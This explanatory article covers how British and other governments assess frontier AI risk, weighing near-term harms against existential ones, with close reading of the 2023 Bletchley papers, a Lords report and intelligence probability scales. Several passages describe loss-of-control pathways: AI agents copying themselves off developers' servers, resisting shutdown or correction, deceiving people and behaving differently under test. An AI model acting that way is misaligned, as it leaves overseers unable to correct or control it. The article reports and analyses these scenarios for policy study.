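# How governments weigh existential risk from frontier AI against near-term harms

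## What is a government risk assessment of frontier AI?

A government risk assessment of frontier AI is a document in which officials, or specialists working for them, judge what harm the most capable AI systems could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Britain has the fullest public record. It starts with three papers the government released in October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and runs to a new national risk register and a set of AI scenarios in the summer of 2026. Other governments publish their own assessments in different forms. Ministers and civil servants can use these assessments to decide which emergencies to rehearse, what to regulate and which research to fund.

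These documents cover a wide range of harms. Some, such as fraud with cloned voices, already have victims. Others, up to human extinction, have never happened, and experts disagree about whether they could. Officials still have to decide how to divide limited money and attention between the two.

### The main terms

The UK Government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper of October 2023, defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as able as the most advanced models of the day. At the time this meant mostly large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fell outside the definition regardless of its power because it does one kind of task. Since the most advanced models change over time, "frontier AI" can refer to very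 different systems in a 2023 assessment and a 2026 one.

A near-term harm is damage that AI already causes or that people expect within a few years, such as fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and lost jobs. The 2023 paper gave the example of criminals stealing login details by using AI to imitate the voice of someone the victim trusts.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass deaths or very large economic loss, but the thresholds differ a lot. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, gives more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as its example. In 2022 the US Congress set a much higher threshold in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which concerns events grave enough to harm or set back human civilisation across the globe. If terrorists used an AI model to help design a pathogen that killed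 two million people, the attack would meet the survey's threshold and arguably the law's. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet the survey's threshold but fall far short of the law's.

The same law defines existential risk narrowly, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (quoted by Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*). Researchers often use a wider definition that also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed everyone would fit both definitions, but a world in which people survived and AI systems permanently held all the power would fit only the wider one.

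Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. For example, an AI agent might copy itself from its developer's servers to machines the developer cannot find. They use "passive loss of control" for cases where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer the outcome, even though no system has disobeyed instructions or escaped. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges the gradual kind more likely.

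"Loss of control" refers to a way things can go wrong, whatever the amount of damage, so it does not mean the same thing as extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology grades loss of control by level, and even its Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work, describes large-scale harm to people, the economy and national security but does not mention human extinction. Conversely, the engineered plague above could be an existential catastrophe even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

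### Likelihood and impact

Nearly all official risk work uses the same simple model. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm" and a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm. An AI model that can write malicious software is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on how likely someone is to use it successfully and how much damage that would cause.

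The obvious way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

A type of fraud that is certain to cost £1 billion next year and an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing £1 trillion have the same expected loss, because 0.001 × £1,000 billion is £1 billion. Few finance ministers would rank them equally, since a country can absorb the fraud as a running cost, but the accident might wreck the country.

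Partly for this reason, governments often keep likelihood and impact separate. The British register plots each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), impact covers seven kinds of damage, including harm to human welfare, the economy and the environment, and the worst consequences count most towards the score. Before scoring a risk, officials decide which version of the event to assess. They use a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

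"A cyberattack" has no single likelihood, because trivial attacks happen all the time and crippling ones are rare. A planner who picks a more severe version will generally have to assign it a lower probability. Each point on the grid therefore represents one version of a risk, and two documents can give the same risk different scores simply because they assessed different versions of it.

### How soon, how likely, how severe

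People usually describe the debate over AI risk as one between "near-term" harms and "existential" ones. "Near-term" refers to timing and "existential" to severity, so they are not opposites. Neither term refers to probability, but readers tend to take "near-term" to mean "proven" and "existential" to mean "speculative", because harms already under way are certain.

Risk estimates are hard to compare unless they separately state the likelihood of harm, its severity and the time window. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered all three when it asked experts about 24 AI risks. It asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years, assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how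 likely they thought each was.

Some invented cases show how freely the scales can combine.

| Harm | How soon | How likely | How severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams with cloned voices | Now | Certain | Small for society per case, large in total |
| An AI-assisted attack that blacks out a country for weeks | Possibly within two years | Low, and hard to estimate | Catastrophic on many thresholds |
| The last paid work in some small clerical trade disappears | The 2040s | High | Mild |
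| AI systems escape control and humanity dies out | Experts disagree | Experts disagree | Existential |

The usual contrast between near-term harms and existential risk hides cases like the blackout, which is both near-term and catastrophic. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank on security policy, complained that this kind of confusion had entered debates over large-scale AI risk. It urged national security staff to concentrate on catastrophes short of extinction, which it considered more likely than existential ones and in need of attention soon. Part of that ranking follows from logic. Anything that kills everyone also kills more than a million people, so a disaster that is *at least* catastrophic can't be less likely than extinction. How much more likely it is remains a matter of judgement.

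The time window can also determine whether an assessment includes a harm at all. British officials look two years ahead for malicious acts such as cyberattacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, while the American law of 2022 covers the next 30 years. A danger that most experts expect in the late 2030s would therefore appear in the American assessment but not the British one, even if both governments agreed about the danger itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that managing a potential loss of control could take substantial preparation, so governments may need to act on a distant harm years before it would occur.

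### The kinds of document and who writes them

A risk register follows the likelihood-and-impact model most closely. Britain's is the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment and is written for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and charities. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, runs the process, but under the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), individual departments are responsible for the risks in their fields and estimate the likelihood and impact of each.

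The grid covers acute risks, meaning discrete events that would need an emergency response. A companion volume, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), lists 26 long-running challenges that wear down security, the economy or society, including AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate register for AI alone. Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that this register includes loss-of-control scenarios. In the United States, the comparable job falls to the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, which must coordinate the 30-year assessment that Congress ordered.

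In intelligence estimates, analysts judge what hostile states, criminals and terrorists can do and probably will do, relying partly on secret sources. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the press release for the three British papers of 2023, the paper on the security risks of generative AI up to 2025 drew on such sources. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, usually writes the estimates of cyber threats. The domestic security service, MI5, also contributes. The House of Lords Library records that MI5's head, Ken McCallum, raised autonomous AI systems that may evade human control as a potential future risk in his annual threat speech in October 2025. The best-known American counterpart is the Annual Threat Assessment from the Director of National Intelligence. The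 March 2026 edition, which Duley reviews in *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, also covers AI.

When nobody can defend a probability, officials use foresight scenarios, which are coherent stories of possible futures. In Britain, the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, writes these scenarios. It prepared *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the science department and the AI Security Institute (AISI), and deliberately did not estimate how likely each of the five scenarios is. A department can consider how its draft policy would fare in each one. The US National Intelligence Council did similar work, with a broader scope, in its *Global Trends* reports.

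A scientific review summarizes what researchers know and where they disagree. The main one for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain's science department publishes it and AISI supplies part of the secretariat, but independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio control the text. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies advises them. The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries on that panel. American agencies often turn to the National Academies for such reviews.

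Model-testing reports are the newest kind of government risk assessment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, examines frontier models before and after release. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes one test. Staff wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from auditors, and reworded them to build a large set. They ran the set on a variety of models and had another language model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies indicates that a model tends to assist with such requests. It does not show how many criminals would ask or whether they would succeed, so a test result is only one input to an estimate of likelihood. AISI acknowledges this gap and works with police, intelligence and cyber specialists to connect test scores to real-world harm. Its American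 counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency, NIST.

Governments also buy studies from outside organisations, and the clearest examples are American. Homeland Security commissioned a report from the research organisation RAND for the assessment that Congress ordered (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). Also in 2024, the State Department received a report on advanced AI from a private firm, Gladstone AI (Claims Journal, 2024).

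### "Not a statement of government policy"

Many of these documents open with a disclaimer. The UK Government Office for Science's 2023 paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, has "Not a statement of government policy" under its title, and the 2026 scenarios have nearly the same line. The main 2023 discussion paper has a broader disclaimer, under which it represents the views of neither the government nor the outside experts who reviewed it, including Bengio and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

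The disclaimer reflects a division of labour in which scientific staff summarise the evidence and ministers decide what to do about it and answer to Parliament. The Government Office for Science explained in 2023 that its paper set out no policy responses, and it invited readers to challenge the conclusions. There is probably a practical motive too, since staff can describe a danger more frankly when the description does not commit anyone to a remedy. Scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government, because departments need a neutral background against which to test such action. It is therefore a mistake to quote a grim scenario as what the government expects to happen, because the scenario is not a forecast and does not include any response by ministers.

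The papers still have official standing. In its October 2023 press release, the government said that it "officially publishes" a report on frontier AI risk, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said Britain was the first country to summarise those risks formally. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, wants departments to treat the 2026 scenarios as a shared baseline. The papers can fairly be described as official evidence, but they don't commit the government to anything, so it is accurate to attribute their judgments to the Government Office for Science but not to call them British policy.

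In a 2025 update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK Government called the National Security Risk Assessment, on which the register is based, its "single, authoritative articulation" of the most serious acute risks. Writers can attribute a quotation from the register, or from a minister's answer in Parliament, to the government itself. Outside studies have the least official standing. The State Department paid for the Gladstone report, but a headline reading "State Department warns" would credit the department with a judgement that Gladstone made.

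## What did Britain's 2023 assessments say about extinction, and on what grounds?

Officials directly addressed extinction in only one of the three papers Britain published before the Bletchley Park summit. In that paper, Annex A, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, and added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. The main discussion paper covers the arguments about losing control of AI but does not extend them to extinction. Annex B looks only as far as 2025, too soon for the question to arise.

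### The arguments about loss of control

The UK Government's discussion paper divides the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms come from ordinary use and include unreliable information, lost jobs and biased decisions. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI for cyberattacks, disinformation or weapons. The evidence was much firmer for some of these risks than for others. Officials could point to criminals who already used AI to write scam messages and imitate voices. On biological and chemical weapons, they reported that experts disagreed about how large the risk was and that researchers had not yet tested whether a chatbot helps an attacker more than a web search does. For loss of control, they had some laboratory results and a chain of reasoning.

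Part of that reasoning concerns passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or does the job as well as a person, and competitors then have to follow. Once production depends on these systems, taking control back becomes expensive, and society may end up in a situation that nobody chose. Officials compared this with climate change, which many people recognise as a problem but struggle to stop. They cited recommendation algorithms that spread extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients. Those cases show that organisations keep using flawed systems, but not that they would be unable to stop.

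The more contentious possibility is that AI systems themselves act to reduce human control. Officials wrote that a system would need both a disposition to do this and enough capability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person, such as a terrorist or someone who believes AI is humanity's natural successor, or from goals the developers never intended. Nobody knows how to prevent such goals reliably, and researchers have seen many examples in the laboratory. A system could also pursue a wide range of goals more easily if people interfered less.

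The evidence on capability was modest. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and many of them moved towards the model's opinion. In simple deception games, larger models lied more persuasively than smaller ones. No AI system in 2023 could copy itself and keep running on the internet without help, although AI agents could do some of the tasks involved. Officials judged that these capabilities did not yet pose a significant risk.

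They also reported that many experts considered the likelihood very low, and that some thought AI would probably never develop the necessary capabilities. Others doubted that anyone can judge how plausible hypothetical systems are. Still others said the subject distracts from present harms, an objection that civil society groups also raised against the summit. Doubt about our ability to judge hypothetical systems counts against confident reassurance as much as against alarm, and the subject could distract from present harms even if the danger is real.

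Officials set out the case for worry step by step, with an example at most steps, while the case against consists largely of reports that some experts disagree. This imbalance doesn't show which side has the better argument, because officials stated in the introduction that they had focused on evidence for risks. The strongest claim they attributed to the worried experts was that loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic". The main text does not mention extinction, and officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

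Oddly, the risk officials put first in the main paper was "a loss of trust in and trustworthiness of this technology", which they called the "overarching risk" and said would permanently deny its benefits to future generations. This combines two different failures. People who reject safe AI give up its benefits for no good reason, but they are right to reject untrustworthy AI, and the failure then is not having built something better. Officials offered no evidence that either loss would be permanent, and no scale on which it would outrank a permanent loss of control. The sentence is probably best read as a statement of purpose, since they then said they were describing the other risks in order to secure the benefits. The idea still had wide support in Whitehall. Officials also listed public anxiety that holds back the use of AI as a risk in both annexes, so forgone benefits appear as a danger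 in all three papers and extinction in only one.

### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

The Government Office for Science based Annex A on desk research and on advice gathered from more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. In its summary, Annex A states that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". A misaligned system pursues its objective in ways that its developers or society did not want. According to the summary, AI systems could pose a threat on this scale only if they stayed ahead of people's safeguards, took control of critical systems and could resist shutdown.

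A footnote defines existential risk as "human extinction or societal collapse". This is much broader than extinction, because a society can collapse while most of its people survive, and their descendants might rebuild it. A reader could therefore accept the sentence because of collapse alone and still think extinction is close to impossible.

The three conditions also fit some disasters much better than others. Officials sketched three pathways to catastrophe:

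- **Misalignment.** A self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and avoids correction.
- **Single point of failure.** One company gets so far ahead that its model controls several key systems, or underlies the models that do, and these then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance.** People grant AI more and more control over critical systems that they don't fully understand, until they can no longer do without it.

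In the body of the paper, officials link the ability to resist shutdown only to misalignment. If a country depended completely on an AI system, the system would not need to resist shutdown, because nobody would dare to turn it off. Misuse fits the three conditions even less well, since a model that helped terrorists design a pathogen would not have to control anything. The summary includes the word "misused" but the matching sentence in the body does not, which may explain the mismatch. The conditions describe how an AI system could take over, and they make existential risk in general look harder to bring about than the rest of the paper supports.

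Even for a takeover, a list of conditions can mislead. Three hurdles sound reassuring because all of them must fall, and the chance of that is

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

As an illustration with invented figures, if the chance of clearing each hurdle were 20% and the hurdles were independent, the chance of clearing all three would be 0.8%. But the hurdles are connected, because an AI system able to outpace every mitigation could probably also evade shutdown. If clearing the first hurdle raised the chance of clearing each of the others to 80%, the overall chance would be 12.8%, sixteen times as high. Officials did not estimate the chance of clearing each hurdle or how much clearing one would affect the others.

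Annex A reports that "many experts" thought the threat "highly unlikely", but does not give the number who thought so. British officials usually tie "highly unlikely" to a range of percentages. The experts' estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Officials stressed that this was not a representative sample. They found somewhat more agreement about which characteristics would be most dangerous: acting autonomously, evading shutdown, cooperating with other capable AI systems, behaving differently under test, and self-improvement. There was no agreed way to measure any of these.

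Officials warned that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, since companies need to keep up excitement to attract investors and users. They wrote that these incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Independent experts generally could not see inside the models, so the people who knew most about them also had the most to gain. The office consulted many of these people, and its acknowledgements name seven from Google DeepMind alone, including the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The warning applies mainly to timelines, because a company benefits when investors believe that its product will soon be very powerful. It is less clear that a company benefits from talk of extinction, which may advertise a model's power but also invites regulation.

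Officials left the existential question open and did not conclude that governments should put it first. They expected future risks to include worse versions of today's, so work on present harms would prepare governments for some of them. They also argued that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". This is convincing for existing harms that get worse, such as fraud, but less so for misalignment, since better fraud controls would do little against a system that resists correction.

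### A horizon that ended in 2025

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is much narrower. It covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and excludes military uses. Officials limited it to the key risks up to 2025 because, they explained, progress was fast, nobody agreed on how to measure it, and the models could do too many things to assess easily. Faced with uncertainty, one team left extinction open as a possibility, while the Annex B team chose a period that ended before extinction could become relevant. Both choices are defensible, but Annex B's omission of extinction isn't evidence that officials considered it and thought it unlikely.

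Within that window, the assessments rated digital risks, including cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse, as the most likely and the most damaging. They forecast that political manipulation would become as significant as these by 2025, and that physical risks would rise as companies built AI into infrastructure. According to the assessments, a model could help violent groups gather knowledge about weapons, but the groups would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

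The short horizon probably helped to put digital crime at the top of the ranking. Criminals need only software to run a scam, and they can copy a successful one within weeks. A weapons programme takes longer, and an AI system that could escape human control would first have to be developed. A ranking for the next 20 years could have been different, even with the same evidence.

Several of the forecasts held up. Officials thought a slowdown in AI unlikely, and none came. They thought open-source models highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025, and at the end of that year the best open models still trailed the leading closed ones by some months. They also thought it unlikely that generative AI would "fully automate computer hacking by 2025". This was only narrowly correct. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that state-backed hackers had used its Claude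 model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign, though people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anyone who took the forecast to mean that people would still do most of the work of hacking would have been badly prepared.

Other forecasts are hard to score. Officials expected that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware, but did not define "novel". They also wrote that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content". No outcome would contradict that forecast, because "could" covers both possibilities and officials did not define "a large proportion". The statement about existential threats in Annex A has the same weakness and also gives no date.

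### The Lords attach dates

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The report uses the national risk register's scale of harm, on which "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. That threshold is far lower than the million deaths that some researchers use. The committee expected the most immediate security risks of the next three years to range from minor to moderate, which on the same scale means at most 200 deaths. It thought catastrophic risks "not likely within three years" but would not rule them out.

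The committee was firmer on existential risk. It formally concluded that existential risks would almost certainly not appear in the next three years, and "highly likely not within the next decade". The preceding paragraph of its report refers to "a non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" with no time limit. The committee hoped that concern would decline, and told the government to keep monitoring all eventualities without letting this distract it from opportunities and "more limited immediate risks". The executive summary calls wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", which goes beyond the chapter it summarises, where the committee found no consensus about the long-term likelihood.

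The three-year judgement had good support. The committee found that systems that could pose an existential risk did not yet exist, and researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute told it that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those required. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from large language models.

The ten-year judgement had less support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the committee that language models were only "a piece of the puzzle" and could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this.

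The committee also cited surveys that gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. Its source, the UK Government's discussion paper, reports that the median respondent in some surveys put the chance at *greater than* 10%. If an existential catastrophe requires human-level AI, a 10% chance of such AI would limit a forecast of catastrophe over roughly the same decade to at most 10%, whereas "greater than 10%" sets no upper limit.

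Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, sent the government's reply on 17 April. It gives a single answer to 14 of the committee's findings and recommendations on risk. Ministers said they took mitigating AI risks, including catastrophic ones, "very seriously", and that a new team in the science department was building an AI risk register to cover both catastrophic and immediate harms. The reply neither accepts nor disputes the committee's judgement on the next three years or the next decade. It mentions existential risk only where it reprints the committee's own summary.

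The committee had also wanted, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how engineering advances could lead to catastrophe and what the warning signs would be, but ministers did not promise one. McLean, the chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that no agreed warning indicators existed. The committee's published reaction concentrated on copyright and market competition. The headline of the UK Parliament's notice of 2 May 2024, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, called for more action on both, and the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, criticised the government's work on copyright as "inadequate and deteriorating".

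### Could any evidence have ruled it out?

The central sentence of Annex A gives very little information about probability, because it is compatible with a chance of one in three or one in a billion. The same wording would also fit welcome outcomes, since in 2023 there was insufficient evidence to rule out that AI would end poverty by 2040. To rule out a risk in practice, people need a level of risk they are prepared to ignore and evidence that the true risk is below it, but officials named no such level.

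The track record was too short to show that the risk of catastrophe was low. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years unharmed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Being 95% confident that *p* is below a given level requires waiting until this figure falls to 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* years. Showing this way that the risk is below one in a thousand a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and in October 2023 ChatGPT was eleven months old. The chance also changes as developers build more capable models.

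Engineers of other dangerous technology study how a design can fail and estimate how often it will. Russell told the House of Lords committee that the nuclear industry has to show how likely sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of language models could not do the same. John McDermid, who studies safety-critical systems at the University of York, did not think this kind of analysis was possible yet for language models. The reason, given in the discussion paper, is that developers specify a learning process rather than the behaviour it produces, and the process yields hundreds of billions of numbers that they can't interpret.

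Tests of existing models could not have ruled out the risk, because the statement concerns *future* frontier AI. The official definition covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the best of the day, so it sets no upper limit on capability. A proof that people can always shut an AI system down would have ruled out the misalignment pathway, but experts disagreed about whether reliable shutdown was feasible. As officials worded it, the statement was practically certain to be true whatever the 50 experts told them, so it reflects the immaturity of AI safety science at least as much as any danger they had found.

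Evidence that current systems cannot plan over long periods or replicate themselves is relevant to a narrower claim about the next three years, provided that progress is not extremely fast. This is why the Lords could reach a firm judgement about that period. The Government Office for Science could also have asked its experts about fixed periods, and their answers would have been more useful to ministers than a possibility with no date.

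### Who has to prove what

How alarming the sentence is depends on who carries the burden of proof. A nuclear regulator who read it about a proposed reactor would refuse the licence, while a minister who read it about a new phone app would probably wait for evidence of harm.

Neither rule works for every decision about AI. A government that paid any price to avoid each catastrophe it couldn't rule out would soon run out of money, because people can imagine catastrophes without limit. A government that waited for proof of an existential threat might not get it until the catastrophe happened. The nuclear standard that Russell described avoids both problems because it requires an estimated failure rate rather than certainty. But developers had no way to calculate that rate, so a strict version of the standard would have halted frontier AI in 2023. Supporters could say that a safety standard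 is meant to do this, and opponents could answer that a test nobody can pass amounts to a ban.

It seems more sensible to require stronger evidence for more costly actions. Research costs little compared with the possible loss, so even a mere possibility can justify some of it. Officials took this position in the UK Government's discussion paper: "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". A ban on training larger models would cost far more, and justifying one requires at least a rough probability, which Annex A does not give.

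By April 2024, the government was using the lack of evidence that had left the existential question open in 2023 as a reason to delay legislation. In the reply to the Lords, Donelan accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, but said the government would not "rush to regulate" while it did not fully understand the risks or remedies. Developers could meanwhile release new models without showing that the chance of catastrophic failure was below any agreed level, so in practice the burden of proof fell on those who wanted binding rules.

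## What does "highly unlikely" mean in an official document?

Annex A comes closest to giving a probability when it says that many experts considered an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely". British intelligence analysts use the same phrase for a chance of 10–20%. Few people would find a risk of extinction or societal collapse that high reassuring, so how reassuring the remark is depends on whether Annex A uses the phrase in this technical sense.

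### The probability yardstick

The technical sense comes from the probability yardstick, a table that gives each of seven phrases a range of percentages. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for British intelligence analysts, is responsible for it. The UK government printed it at the end of Annex B in this form:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
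| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

According to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts write "unlikely" instead of "30%" because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data and a single figure would look too precise. The table limits the range of probabilities each phrase can cover. It also discourages sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but don't commit the analyst to anything.

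Six gaps of five percentage points separate the ranges, so 30% of the scale has no phrase. An analyst who puts the chance of an event at 7% has to round it to "remote chance" or "highly unlikely". PHIA doesn't explain the gaps. The likeliest reason is that the limits are approximate (in the 2025 version, 11 of the 14 have an "approximately equal" sign), and people working from judgement can rarely tell 22% from 24%. The gaps also keep neighbouring phrases distinct.

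### The American and NATO scales

American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive gives two interchangeable phrases for each probability range, such as "very unlikely" and "highly improbable". NATO has a third scale, with only five steps, which Mandel and Irwin used in an experiment for *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021).

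| Britain | United States | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance, 0–5% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | (no separate phrase) |
| Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, under 10% |
| Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 10–40% |
| Realistic possibility, 40–50% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Even chance, 40–60% |
| Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 60–90% |
| Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, over 90% |
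| Almost certain, 95–100% | Almost certain, 95–99% | (no separate phrase) |

The American ranges have no gaps between them, so 7% has a phrase, but 20% has two because it is where two ranges meet. The NATO scale creates a worse problem, because "highly unlikely" means less than 10% there and 10–20% in Britain, which is a NATO member. A British officer could correctly describe a 5% chance as "highly unlikely" in a NATO report but would have to call it a "remote chance" in a British one.

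### Confidence is a separate rating

Both countries distinguish the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in that probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. The same person might also say 50% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change the estimate a lot.

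British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low. PHIA tells them to consider the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. ODNI prohibits American analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, to avoid confusion.

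The confusion persisted anyway. NIU (2024), a US National Intelligence University paper with information up to April 2019, says that agencies used different criteria and that their products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. It also points out that likelihood and confidence ratings depend on much the same considerations. In its example, an analyst can plausibly write that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia and claim moderate confidence, but it is nonsensical to write that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and claim low confidence.

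The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. There is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and in that case the chance of catastrophe is 5%. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200, which is roughly fifty times the original figure. Analysts who have little confidence in a very low probability should therefore usually report a higher one.

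### Did Annex A adopt the yardstick?

The UK Government printed the yardstick after the last numbered paragraph of Annex A but did not explicitly say that the text follows it.

The wording is mixed evidence on whether officials were using the yardstick. They called it "almost certain" that frontier models would improve and "highly likely" that a few companies would build them, much as an intelligence analyst would. But when they returned to existential risk in the body of the paper, they described many experts' view as "very low likelihood", which isn't on the yardstick and would be an odd choice for 10–20%. They were also reporting other people's views, and they did not record asking those people to use the yardstick.

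In ordinary English, "highly unlikely" can mean much less than 10%. A passenger told that a crash was highly unlikely would not board if she thought this meant one flight in ten. The experts may have meant one in a hundred or one in a million. The phrase "very low likelihood" makes the ordinary reading seem more plausible, but a reader who looks up "highly unlikely" in the table at the back will find 10–20%.

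The sentence would also fall short of the standards for intelligence analysts. In its Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) asks for judgements with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a time frame, and tells analysts to explain any probability terms outside the yardstick. These rules cover members of the Intelligence Analysis Profession who do all-source assessment, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, so they did not necessarily bind the Government Office for Science. Officials gave the sentence no confidence rating and no time frame. The time frame matters because, if the yearly risk is constant, a 15% chance over ten years is about 1.6% a year, but over a hundred years it is about 0.16% a year.

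Annex B doesn't say that it uses the yardstick either, but there is stronger reason to think it does. It draws partly on intelligence assessments and uses the yardstick's phrases throughout, including the distinctive "realistic possibility". It describes a realistic possibility that generative AI would speed up work on technologies such as quantum computing by 2025. On the yardstick, that means a close to even chance, though many readers would take it to mean a small one. Annex B also forecast that generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, which on the yardstick means a 25–35% chance that it would.

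Read by the yardstick, the House of Lords committee's conclusions of February 2024 contradict each other. "Highly likely not within the next decade" would mean a 10–20% chance of an existential catastrophe in ten years, but the committee also wrote of a "remote chance" with no time limit, which would mean at most 5%. The chance over all time can't be smaller than the chance over the next ten years, so the committee can't have meant both phrases in the yardstick's sense.

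At least one newspaper also got the source of the "highly unlikely" judgement wrong. City AM's *No10*, a report published before the Bletchley Park summit, attributed it to experts in the Government Office for Science, but the office had described the opinion of many experts without endorsing it.

### How readers interpret the phrases

In some of the best-known experiments, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the IPCC had in mind. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes one online study in which people could click through to the official table of probability ranges, but did so only about one time in eight. Their ranges overlapped the official ones by 18.5% on average,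 compared with 33.6% for people who saw the numbers printed beside the words. Printing the numbers also worked better in later replications, one of which had samples from 24 countries and 17 languages.

Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale on 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, for example that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. One group saw only the words. The others also had either a link to the table, a range that appeared when they hovered over the phrase, or the range in brackets. Fewer than half of the people with the link ever opened it.

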